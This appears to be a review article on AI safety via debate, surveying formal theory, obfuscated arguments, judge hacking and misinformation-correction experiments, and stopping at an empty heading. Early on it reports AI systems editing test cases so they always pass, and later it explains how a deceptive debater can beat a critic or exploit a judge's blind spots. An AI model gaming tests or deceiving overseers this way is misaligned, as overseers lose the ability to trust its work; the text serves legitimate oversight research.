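# Is Correcting Persuasion Easier Than Producing It? The Evidence on Truthful Critics, Skilled Manipulators and Human Judges

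## The assumption and what would count as evidence for it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question before a judge, usually a person, who then picks the answer that seems true. The method depends on the assumption that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still tell a truthful speaker from a skilled liar after hearing them argue. Much of the evidence on that assumption comes from psychology experiments on misinformation, fact-checking, lie detection and mock trials, few of which were designed to test anything like a debate.

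### How debate could help a judge who knows less

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their outputs. Training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent, so it works badly when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes how AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming often leave the problem unsolved and edit the test cases so that they always pass. A rater who sees only that the tests passed will reward the cheating. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

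Debate adds a second system with the same abilities and a reason to object. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. Training rewards the winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. Each system therefore gains by finding flaws in the other's answer, and the judge only has to recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

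Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement brings up something the judge had overlooked, and the exchange ends when neither side has anything left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never surveys every destination. If both debaters are strong, the single line of attack they choose should be the one most likely to overturn the answer, and an answer that survives it would probably have survived the others. (For an idealised judge and perfect debaters there are proofs that such a game can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.)

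Researchers have since begun to train models this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did so with an AI judge and found that extra rounds of argument helped more when the judge was weaker.

### The central claim

The usefulness of debate rests on the claim that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hoped that training would push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it doesn't, the same training rewards whichever system deceives the judge best.

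The main reason to believe the claim is that a lie has to be consistent with the facts around it. In an informal game at OpenAI, two people saw a photograph that the judge could not see. One argued truthfully that it showed a cat, and the other argued that it showed a dog. The truthful player might point to a small rectangle and say that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would show more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is none. The argument continues until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the truthful player may reveal to the judge. Honest players usually won, but this is weak evidence, and OpenAI gave one reason. People find it hard to invent detailed lies, so the players usually had to limit how fast the judge could demand information, whereas an AI system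 may have no such difficulty.

There are also reasons to doubt the assumption. Judges may prefer what they already believe. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that debate might improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on. Researchers now use the term judge hacking for cases where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one.

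*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make a system safe. One of its key assumptions is that human judgement is sufficiently reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute still treats this as a research problem. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, the institute asks whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model was correct if one copy pointed out the flaws in the other's argument.

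### Four things "easier to correct" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from a phrase with several meanings. "Correcting is easier than producing" could mean that:

- a correction moves belief further than the falsehood did;
- a truthful speaker beats a deceptive one when the judge hears both;
- a refutation costs less effort than a lie;
- the judge ends on the right side more often than they would have without the critic.

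A debate ends in a choice between two answers, so it matters both who wins and whether the critic improved the verdict. When one answer is true and the other false, the truthful speaker's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. If it exceeds one half, training that rewards the winner will favor honesty on average. Judging whether the critic improved the verdict also requires a baseline. If judges are right 80% of the time on their own and 70% of the time after a debate, the truthful side still wins most debates, but the judges would have done better without the debate. Debate can also improve verdicts even when the truthful side often loses. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, though the truthful debater still lost more than two debates in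 five.

Brandolini's law, a popular adage, holds that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. This is doubtful even as a rule of thumb. A commenter quoted in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019) offered mathematics as a counterexample, since mathematicians need very little time to dismiss an obviously wrong proof of a famous problem. In a debate, a refutation wins if it convinces the judge, however much effort it took. Effort becomes decisive only when neither debater can find the flaw with the computing power available. Researchers call a long, plausible argument with such a flaw an obfuscated argument, and it is a serious problem for the theory of debate.

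That leaves the distance that belief travels, which is what most misinformation experiments measure. It is easy to mistake for a verdict.

### Distance moved and side reached

In a hypothetical debate, judges rate a false claim from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true), and a judge above 50 picks the false answer. Judge A starts at 30. A false message moves A to 70, and a correction brings A back to 40. The misinformation effect is the change that the false message caused, which is 40 points. The correction effect is the change from the false message alone to the message plus correction, which is 30 points. The persistence effect is the part of the false message's effect that remains after the correction, which is 10 points. The correction moved A less than the false message did, but A still picks the true answer.

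| Judge | Start | After false message | After correction | Misinformation effect | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 | right |
| B | 45 | 85 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 10 | wrong |
| C | 80 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 30 | −20 | wrong |

Judge B hears the same message and the same correction as A, and all three effects are the same, but B started 15 points higher and so ends up believing the false claim. For Judge C, the correction is three times as strong as the false message, but C is still wrong because C already believed the claim before hearing the message. So a correction can produce the right verdict even when it moves belief less than the lie did, and can fail to produce it even when it moves belief more.

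Published studies report such effects as a standardised effect size, d, which lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales. d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. If that standard deviation is 25 points, a d of 0.4 is a difference of 10 points. Like the raw difference, d doesn't show which side of 50 people ended on.

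Mixing up these effects can make corrections look ineffective. A well-known review by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of d = 0.11 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the review had given each persistence effect a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effects. For Judge A, that would mean averaging 30 and −10 to get 10, which is neither how far the correction moved A nor where it left A. The correction effects alone averaged d = 0.39. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler's group, defended the pooling because only 28% of the experiments reported both effects and because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a misconception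 or merely weaken it. That question is reasonable, but in a judged debate a correction can be enough even if it leaves much of the misconception in place.

### Measuring speakers and judges

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one speaker argues to the judge unopposed. Experimenters assign that speaker the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, and the judge may ask questions. Comparing debate with consultancy separates the effect of adding an opposing speaker from the effect of hearing an informed argument at all.

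Truth advantage is the amount by which arguing for a true claim persuades better than arguing for a false one, other things equal. Keeping other things equal is difficult. If honest speakers in a study are also better informed or more practised, their success is only weak evidence of a truth advantage. The cleanest comparison has the same speaker, or the same AI model, argue both sides.

On the judge's side, two quantities need separating. Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, whatever their truth. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of true claims that a person accepts and FA, for false alarms, the share of false claims that the person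 accepts. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with one half at zero. (Despite the similar symbol, d′ is not the effect size d.) A d′ of zero means guessing. A negative c means a leaning towards "true", a positive c a leaning towards "false".

Suppose someone accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Their d′ is about 1.1 and their c about −0.3. After a warning about misinformation, they accept only 20% of the false claims but also only 60% of the true ones. Their d′ is still 1.1, and c has moved to +0.3. The warning made them more suspicious but no better at telling truth from falsehood, though it would look successful if only false claims were tested. In consultancy, this shift matters because a more suspicious judge rejects more lies and more truths. In a debate, the judge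 has to pick one of two opposing answers, so better discrimination helps but general suspicion does not.

### Comparing a study with a judged debate

Irving and Askell listed what an informative debate experiment would need. Among other things, the experimenters must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. Human liars should also not reveal themselves through tone of voice or hesitation, since an AI system might not. Most persuasion research meets only some of these conditions. Six features of a study are especially useful for judging how far its results apply to debate: the presence of an opponent, timing, equal skill, checkable evidence, the judge's prior belief, and stakes.

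In a typical misinformation experiment, the false message is a fixed text, and nobody defends it against the correction. A deceptive debater can attack the critic's evidence or invent a new explanation, so such experiments may overstate how well correction works in a debate. But the critic in a debate can also press the liar on the weakest part of the story, which a prepared correction cannot do.

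Timing matters because a debate puts both cases before the judge in one sitting, before the verdict, while a fact-check may arrive days after the false story, when people have already made up their minds or told their friends. Speaking order can also matter. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work suggested that judges may favour whoever speaks second.

The original proposal explicitly requires equal skill, because a debater that is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this condition in principle. Human studies rarely come close to meeting it, and often set a professional fact-checker against an amateur rumour, or a polished falsehood against a one-line denial. Equally matched debaters also need practice, because an experiment with debaters picked at random might find that honesty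 wins and miss that practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. The critic also has to know something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code and logic tasks, debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify.

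Checkable evidence gives the judge something that neither speaker can fake. Irving and colleagues describe the extreme case without it, a coin that both debaters have seen and the judge never will, where no argument about heads or tails can help. In many experiments, the speakers have read a text that the judge has not, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. The speakers' extra information stands in for greater intelligence, but imperfectly, because a quotation is easier to check than a chain of expert reasoning.

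The difference between Judges A and B came from their prior beliefs. Some debate studies now include prior belief in their design. For example, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream and with sceptical views about COVID-19. A study whose participants start with no opinion provides little evidence about a liar who tells people what they already think.

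The stakes affect both how careful a judge is and how often the truth has to win. A volunteer rating headlines for a small fee loses nothing by being wrong and may barely read the correction, whereas a juror has good reason to be attentive. Buhl and colleagues distinguish settings where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage from those where a single one could be disastrous. A judge who sides with the truthful speaker nine times in ten might be good enough for the first kind of setting, provided that training continues and the errors stay small. In the second kind, a deceptive system might need to mislead the judge only once.

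## What formal theory says about when the truthful side wins

The mathematical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters and a simple but reliable judge, the truthful side wins on questions far harder than any the judge could check alone. Most later theory is about how much of this result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

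### How a debate narrows a dispute

Complexity theorists consider a computation manageable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is very hard to find. For example, a large sudoku may take a long time to fill in, but a finished grid is quick to check. The class PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. One example is deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. PSPACE includes all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, much more.

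A judge with a single adviser can handle NP, because the adviser supplies the proof and the judge checks it. If H is the judge's verdict on question q, the answer is "yes" when

∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some statement x that makes the judge say yes. An opponent who may reply with a statement y changes the condition to

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice now needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says in reply. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, with a judge who only ever does a polynomial amount of work.

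Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. The second figure should be 10, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice has to split again, and each time she has to put the extra prime in one of the halves. After at most seven splits, she is defending the claim that one particular number, say 91, is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and Alice loses. The judge has done only a few additions and one easy check. If the range were all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there would be about 10³⁰ candidates, but the halving would take only 100 rounds. If Alice gives the true total, Bob has no winning challenge, because she can also give true figures for every split.

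The proof assumes that the judge evaluates the last step correctly and that the debaters play optimally. To play optimally, Bob must always know which half contains the extra prime, so he has to count the primes in each half himself. He could do this with unlimited computing power, but real debaters don't have that. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies.

### One false step in a thousand

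Suppose a liar supports a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and only one is false. If a critic knows that the error is in step 637 and points it out, the judge can settle the debate by checking that step alone, so the length of the argument doesn't help the liar.

Now suppose the critic knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he worked out the right answer another way, but doesn't know which step is wrong. A step picked at random has one chance in 1,000 of being the false one, so he needs 500 checks for an even chance of finding it. Halving doesn't help either, because he doesn't know which half to challenge.

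The judge cannot take the critic's word that the argument contains an error, since a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge starts at even odds and checks one step that turns out to be correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.03%. After 100 different steps have passed, it is only 52.6%.

A capable AI critic could read 1,000 simple steps and find the bad one. The problem becomes serious when each step is a hard claim that needs its own long argument, making the whole argument too large for either debater to examine. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has publicly factored. The liar says it has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above X. At least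 one of these statements must be false, but a critic who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work on a judge, because the critic can explain that showing that a number is composite is much easier than factoring it.

They also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that has even odds of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but neither debater knows which. The liar can then defend each of the two statements in the same way, which gives four statements, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024, of which exactly one is false and all are equally suspect. So a liar can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. This is a difficulty for the claim that lying is harder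 than refuting, because a critic can know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

### The human debates behind the problem

The problem came up in practice, in debates between people at OpenAI. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the first series, from late 2019. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. One puzzle asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

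Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed what they had meant by a word once the original meaning became inconvenient. The researchers therefore changed the rules. Debaters had to break their arguments into short claims, and each round moved on to a single disputed claim. They could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a statement, so that a liar could not adapt the meaning of that statement to later events. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in.)

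These rules made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics question they had been studying. The steps sounded like things an honest physicist would say. Judges could not identify the liar by the length of the argument either, because honest arguments were also long. Two honest arguments they wrote out for comparison had more than 20 claims each, with large parts still missing. To win, the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

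This is good evidence that skilled people can produce such arguments on demand, but much weaker evidence about how often those arguments win. Barnes and Christiano published examples rather than win rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also concluded, on theoretical grounds, that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which falls far short of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may use random checks and accept a small risk of error.

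### Rules that protect a limited critic

One reply is to forbid arguments that are too large to examine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater's work to be manageable as well as the judge's. In its protocols, one debater writes out the whole chain of reasoning in steps that a person could check. The other predicts what a person would say about each step and points to one that fails, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can win with little more computation than it would need to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. If an AI system drafted a long contract, for instance, a human rater would see only a small, fixed number of sentences from it.

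In the 1,000-step example, the critic reads all 1,000 steps. That is possible only if the argument is short enough for a debater to write out in full, with nothing left to expand later. For a software system, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Much expert knowledge doesn't come with such an argument. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet have no step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow.

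Some kinds of task may not need a second debater. A classical theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. But its proof relies on exact mathematical definitions of every step, and the theorem fails when some steps require a person's judgement. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors made the provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) partly overcomes this limitation with efficient single-prover protocols for computations that include such judgements.

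A second reply still allows large arguments but changes who loses when nobody can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed this approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

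Suppose Alice presents the flawed argument of 1,000 steps and Bob rates every step 99.9% likely. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't point to a rating that is clearly wrong. But a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 steps adds up to one expected error, which is enough to undermine the conclusion, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is obfuscated.

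Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice with a sound argument of 1,000 steps, so she can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. If a true answer has only fragile arguments in its favour, the judge will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of mistake, and they argue against trusting any argument that depends very precisely on many fuzzy human judgements. That seems right for an overseer who can tolerate rejecting good work, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to choose between two answers, since rejecting a true answer may mean acting on a false one.

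The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. The blog post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* discusses another weakness, which the original paper had listed as an open problem. One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but this works only if the pieces are independent, and the protocol cannot check that they are. The blogger does not work on debate, and no one who does had checked the analysis.

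*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one subclaim to pursue. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from her list has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four, chance of being false. Ten such picks would catch her about 94% of the time. If Alice instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry may be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50, but the rule lets him object that the argument is too sensitive.

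The number ρ measures this sensitivity, and Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. ρ is 4 in the two-thirds case and 1,000 in a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true. If each subclaim has its own argument, and so on for d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions would probably expose the lie. If each argument has 99 subclaims, a full search would have to check about 9.5 billion statements at the bottom level.

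Honest play is also a dominant strategy in the new protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee covers each individual question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. But the new protocol handles the same class of problems, those with stable arguments, and its designers proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Handling fragile arguments would therefore require using more of the structure of human judgement.

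### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they must look at. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

They treat a computation as a network of s simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob accepts her answer or names one operation that she got wrong. The judge reads the location, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits: Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. The total, log₂(s) + 3, is 13 bits for a computation of 1,024 operations and about 33 for a billion. More generally, they proved that for any question a debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits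 proportional to the logarithm of the question's size.

These numbers are very small, but they measure symbols rather than time, and a person may need an hour of background reading to judge a single step of a physics argument. The theorem also assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows where the mistake is. It shows that the judge's attention need not be the bottleneck if the critic can find the flaw, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

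### When interested parties disclose evidence

Economists have studied a related question since the 1980s without using complexity theory. In their models, speakers know the facts and want to influence a decision. In the simplest versions, speakers can hide evidence but not forge it.

The classic paper is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986). Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and can either prove it or keep quiet. A sophisticated buyer can work out the quality without hearing from anyone else. A seller with a 10 will prove it, so silence means 9 or less. A seller with a 9 then has reason to prove that too, and so on down the scale, until silence means 0. A naive buyer takes silence to mean average quality, 5, so sellers with worse products benefit from keeping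 quiet.

If the seller has a rival who has the same evidence and wants the buyer to think badly of the product, the seller proves any quality above 5 and the rival proves any quality below it, so even the naive buyer learns the truth. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker, but can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a debate, the parties' interests are completely opposed, which is encouraging.

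In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica model speakers who choose what to investigate and a decision-maker who sees the results undistorted. They found that, broadly, adding speakers or making their interests more opposed cannot reduce the information the decision-maker gets. The result depends on each speaker being able to add any information to what the others have revealed. Obfuscated arguments violate this condition, because the critic can't reveal a flaw that he can't find.

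Allowing speakers to fabricate evidence changes the result much more. In the extreme case, both sides can make up equally good evidence for anything and the judge can check none of it. Each side's chance of winning then doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the two answers are equally likely to be true, the judge is right half the time, and having an opponent doesn't help. The hidden coin toss that Irving and his co-authors gave as a hopeless case for debate is one example.

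Most real settings lie in between. Suppose the critic exposes a fabrication with probability r, and otherwise a careful judge can only guess. The truthful side then wins with probability r + (1 − r)/2. Now suppose the judge is naive and always believes the more impressive story, and the liar can always invent one. The truthful side then wins only when it exposes the fabrication, which happens with probability r. If r is 0.4, the same critic wins 70% of debates before the careful judge and 40% before the naive one.

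### Judges with predictable errors

All the debate protocols above rely on the judge's answer to the final small question. The proofs model human judgement as an oracle, meaning something that returns an answer whenever it is asked a question. They show that a debate reaches the conclusion those answers would support if someone could collect all of them. If the answers are biased, the conclusion can be false even when the protocol works perfectly.

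A judge's random mistakes are easier to deal with than systematic ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for judges whose answers vary by chance, and in their model, repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority result makes the verdict as reliable as one likes. Repetition doesn't help with a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, this argument implies that the judge's performance in the worst case, among the claims a debater can reach, matters more than its average performance.

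A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the small claims that could come up at the end of a debate and has a firm misconception about the other 1%. If the final claim were chosen at random, the judge would be right 99% of the time. But the liar designs the argument and can try to put its one false step where the judge has a misconception. The critic can then point to the flaw, but the judge will see nothing wrong, so a liar who can always place the false step this way will always win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) had proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, a measure that fits this concern.

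Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggested that juries might reduce the danger, provided that their members do not share the same biases. If three judges each have misconceptions about 1% of claims, and these misconceptions are unrelated, a judge who is fooled will usually be outvoted by the other two. The majority would be wrong on only about 3 claims in 10,000. If all three had the same misconceptions, the majority would be wrong on the full 1%, and adding more judges with those misconceptions would not help.

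Even the diverse jury has weak points, and a debater that can search through enough arguments may find them. How much a jury helps therefore depends on how difficult that search is and how much people's errors differ. Voudouris and colleagues also left open how much weight to give confident jurors, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether to include AI models alongside people. Carro and colleagues have begun to test such panels.

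## Laboratory experiments on correcting a false claim afterwards

People who hear a false explanation of an event often keep using it after learning that it is false, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists have studied this predictable error, the persistence effect, since the 1980s. Most of the literature calls it the continued influence effect. A judge who makes this error might accept a truthful critic's refutation of a lie and still reason from the lie when choosing between the two answers.

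### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988 and that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made well known, mainly through a 1994 paper. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire investigation. An early message mentioned a short circuit near a closet that held oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group later read a correction saying that the closet had contained no such materials. Another group read the false message without a correction. A comparison group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders.

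The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and then answered questions. Some questions were about facts in the messages, while others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know the students' groups counted the answers that relied on paint, gas or careless storage. The uncorrected group averaged 3.88 such answers, the corrected group 3.40 and the comparison group 1.13. The misinformation effect was therefore 2.75 answers, the correction effect 0.48 and the persistence effect 2.27. The correction effect was too small to distinguish from chance, although 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction.

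In other experiments, people also remembered the correction but still relied on the false claim. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that about 30% of readers in Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's original study kept using the false cause, and 97% of those readers could recall the correction. Corrections usually work better than they did with Johnson and Seifert's students. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people who read a correction typically rely on the falsehood less than people who read no correction, but often more than people who never saw the falsehood.

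Relying on a false cause in passing is different from endorsing it. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only eight of the 61 students blamed the paint and gas. The others named causes such as faulty wiring or arson, or left the space blank. This doesn't show that the correction worked, because most of the uncorrected students must have answered the same way. But a debate ends with a direct question like this, so counting passing inferences that rely on the false cause may exaggerate how often a judge would get it wrong.

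Johnson and Seifert ran a second experiment, with 81 students, to test whether a correction works better when it comes with another explanation. Some students learned that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of inferences of each kind.

| What the students read | Paint-and-gas inferences | Arson inferences |
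|---|---|---|
| False cause, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| False cause, then a bare correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| False cause, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The students in the last row never read about paint or gas in the closet, but still scored 2.10 because the coder also counted any remark about carelessness. If 2.10 is the floor, the false message added 2.22 inferences. The bare correction removed 8% of that and the correction with an alternative removed 77%. This comparison slightly favors the alternative because the students in the last row also had a rival cause to think about. Each group also had only about 20 students. Students who had read the arson alternative mostly stopped using the paint and gas cylinders to explain the fire, but across both memory tests they still mentioned the items themselves about as often as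 everyone else who had read about them.

### Why the false cause lingers

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event that links the facts by cause and effect. The paint and gas explain the explosions and the toxic fumes. If a correction takes them away and puts nothing in their place, the reader has explosions and fumes without a cause. An incomplete model is uncomfortable and hard to reason with, so people go back to the complete one. On this account, the petrol-soaked rags helped so much because they filled the gap that the paint and gas had left.

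The comparison group in the first experiment supports this view. Most of its members remembered that the shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, but they rarely used that fact to explain anything. To shape people's explanations, an idea therefore needed a causal role as well as a place in memory. Research on impressions of people also fits this view. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether a retracted accusation still affects people's opinion of someone. One possible reason is that these experiments often describe a person through a list of unrelated acts, so removing one act leaves nothing unexplained.

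The other main account is that the failure happens during recall. On this account, people store both the false claim and its correction in memory. The claim comes to mind automatically, but remembering that it was wrong takes effort, which people sometimes don't make before using the claim. Someone may recall the correction when a researcher asks about it, yet not think of it when asked about toxic fumes. In line with this account, researchers have found that false claims continued to influence people more after correction when the claims were more familiar and when people remembered the correction less well.

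An older theory held that a false claim keeps influencing readers after it is corrected because it takes effort to revise every conclusion they have already drawn from it. Johnson and Seifert tested this in 1994 by correcting some readers straight away, before they could draw many conclusions. These readers made as many inferences from the falsehood as readers who saw the correction later in the story.

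The two remaining accounts are compatible, and until recently nobody had measured the mental models directly. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) did so in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They gave 435 people a story about a waterworks that shut down after fish died, in which a company was falsely accused of dumping toxic chemicals. The researchers asked open questions about the situation after the accusation and again after its retraction, to measure how much each reader relied on the accusation at each point. They also varied whether the accusation and the retraction each came from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and whether readers learned the source before or after reading the statement.

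A retracted accusation influenced readers more when the accuser was more credible, and less when the retractor was more credible. Both effects appeared only when readers knew the source beforehand. If memory retrieval alone were responsible, learning about the source afterwards should also have mattered, because readers still learned it before making their final judgement. The readers' mental models accounted for the whole effect of the accuser's credibility but only part of the effect of the retractor's, so incomplete updating is probably only part of the explanation.

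This suggests that a critic in a debate may achieve little by showing that a liar is generally unreliable once the judge has absorbed the liar's explanation. A better reply would give the judge a different explanation of the same facts. Debate makes that fairly natural, since the truthful speaker has their own answer to defend, but it is not always possible. A critic facing an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot say where the reasoning fails, which is close to telling the judge that the closet was empty without offering another explanation.

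In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants who read a warning explaining the persistence effect in detail before the story relied less on the retracted information, but still relied on it to some extent. Judges in a debate know from the start that one of two opposing answers must be false, and an experimenter could easily give them this detailed warning too.

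### How large the effects are

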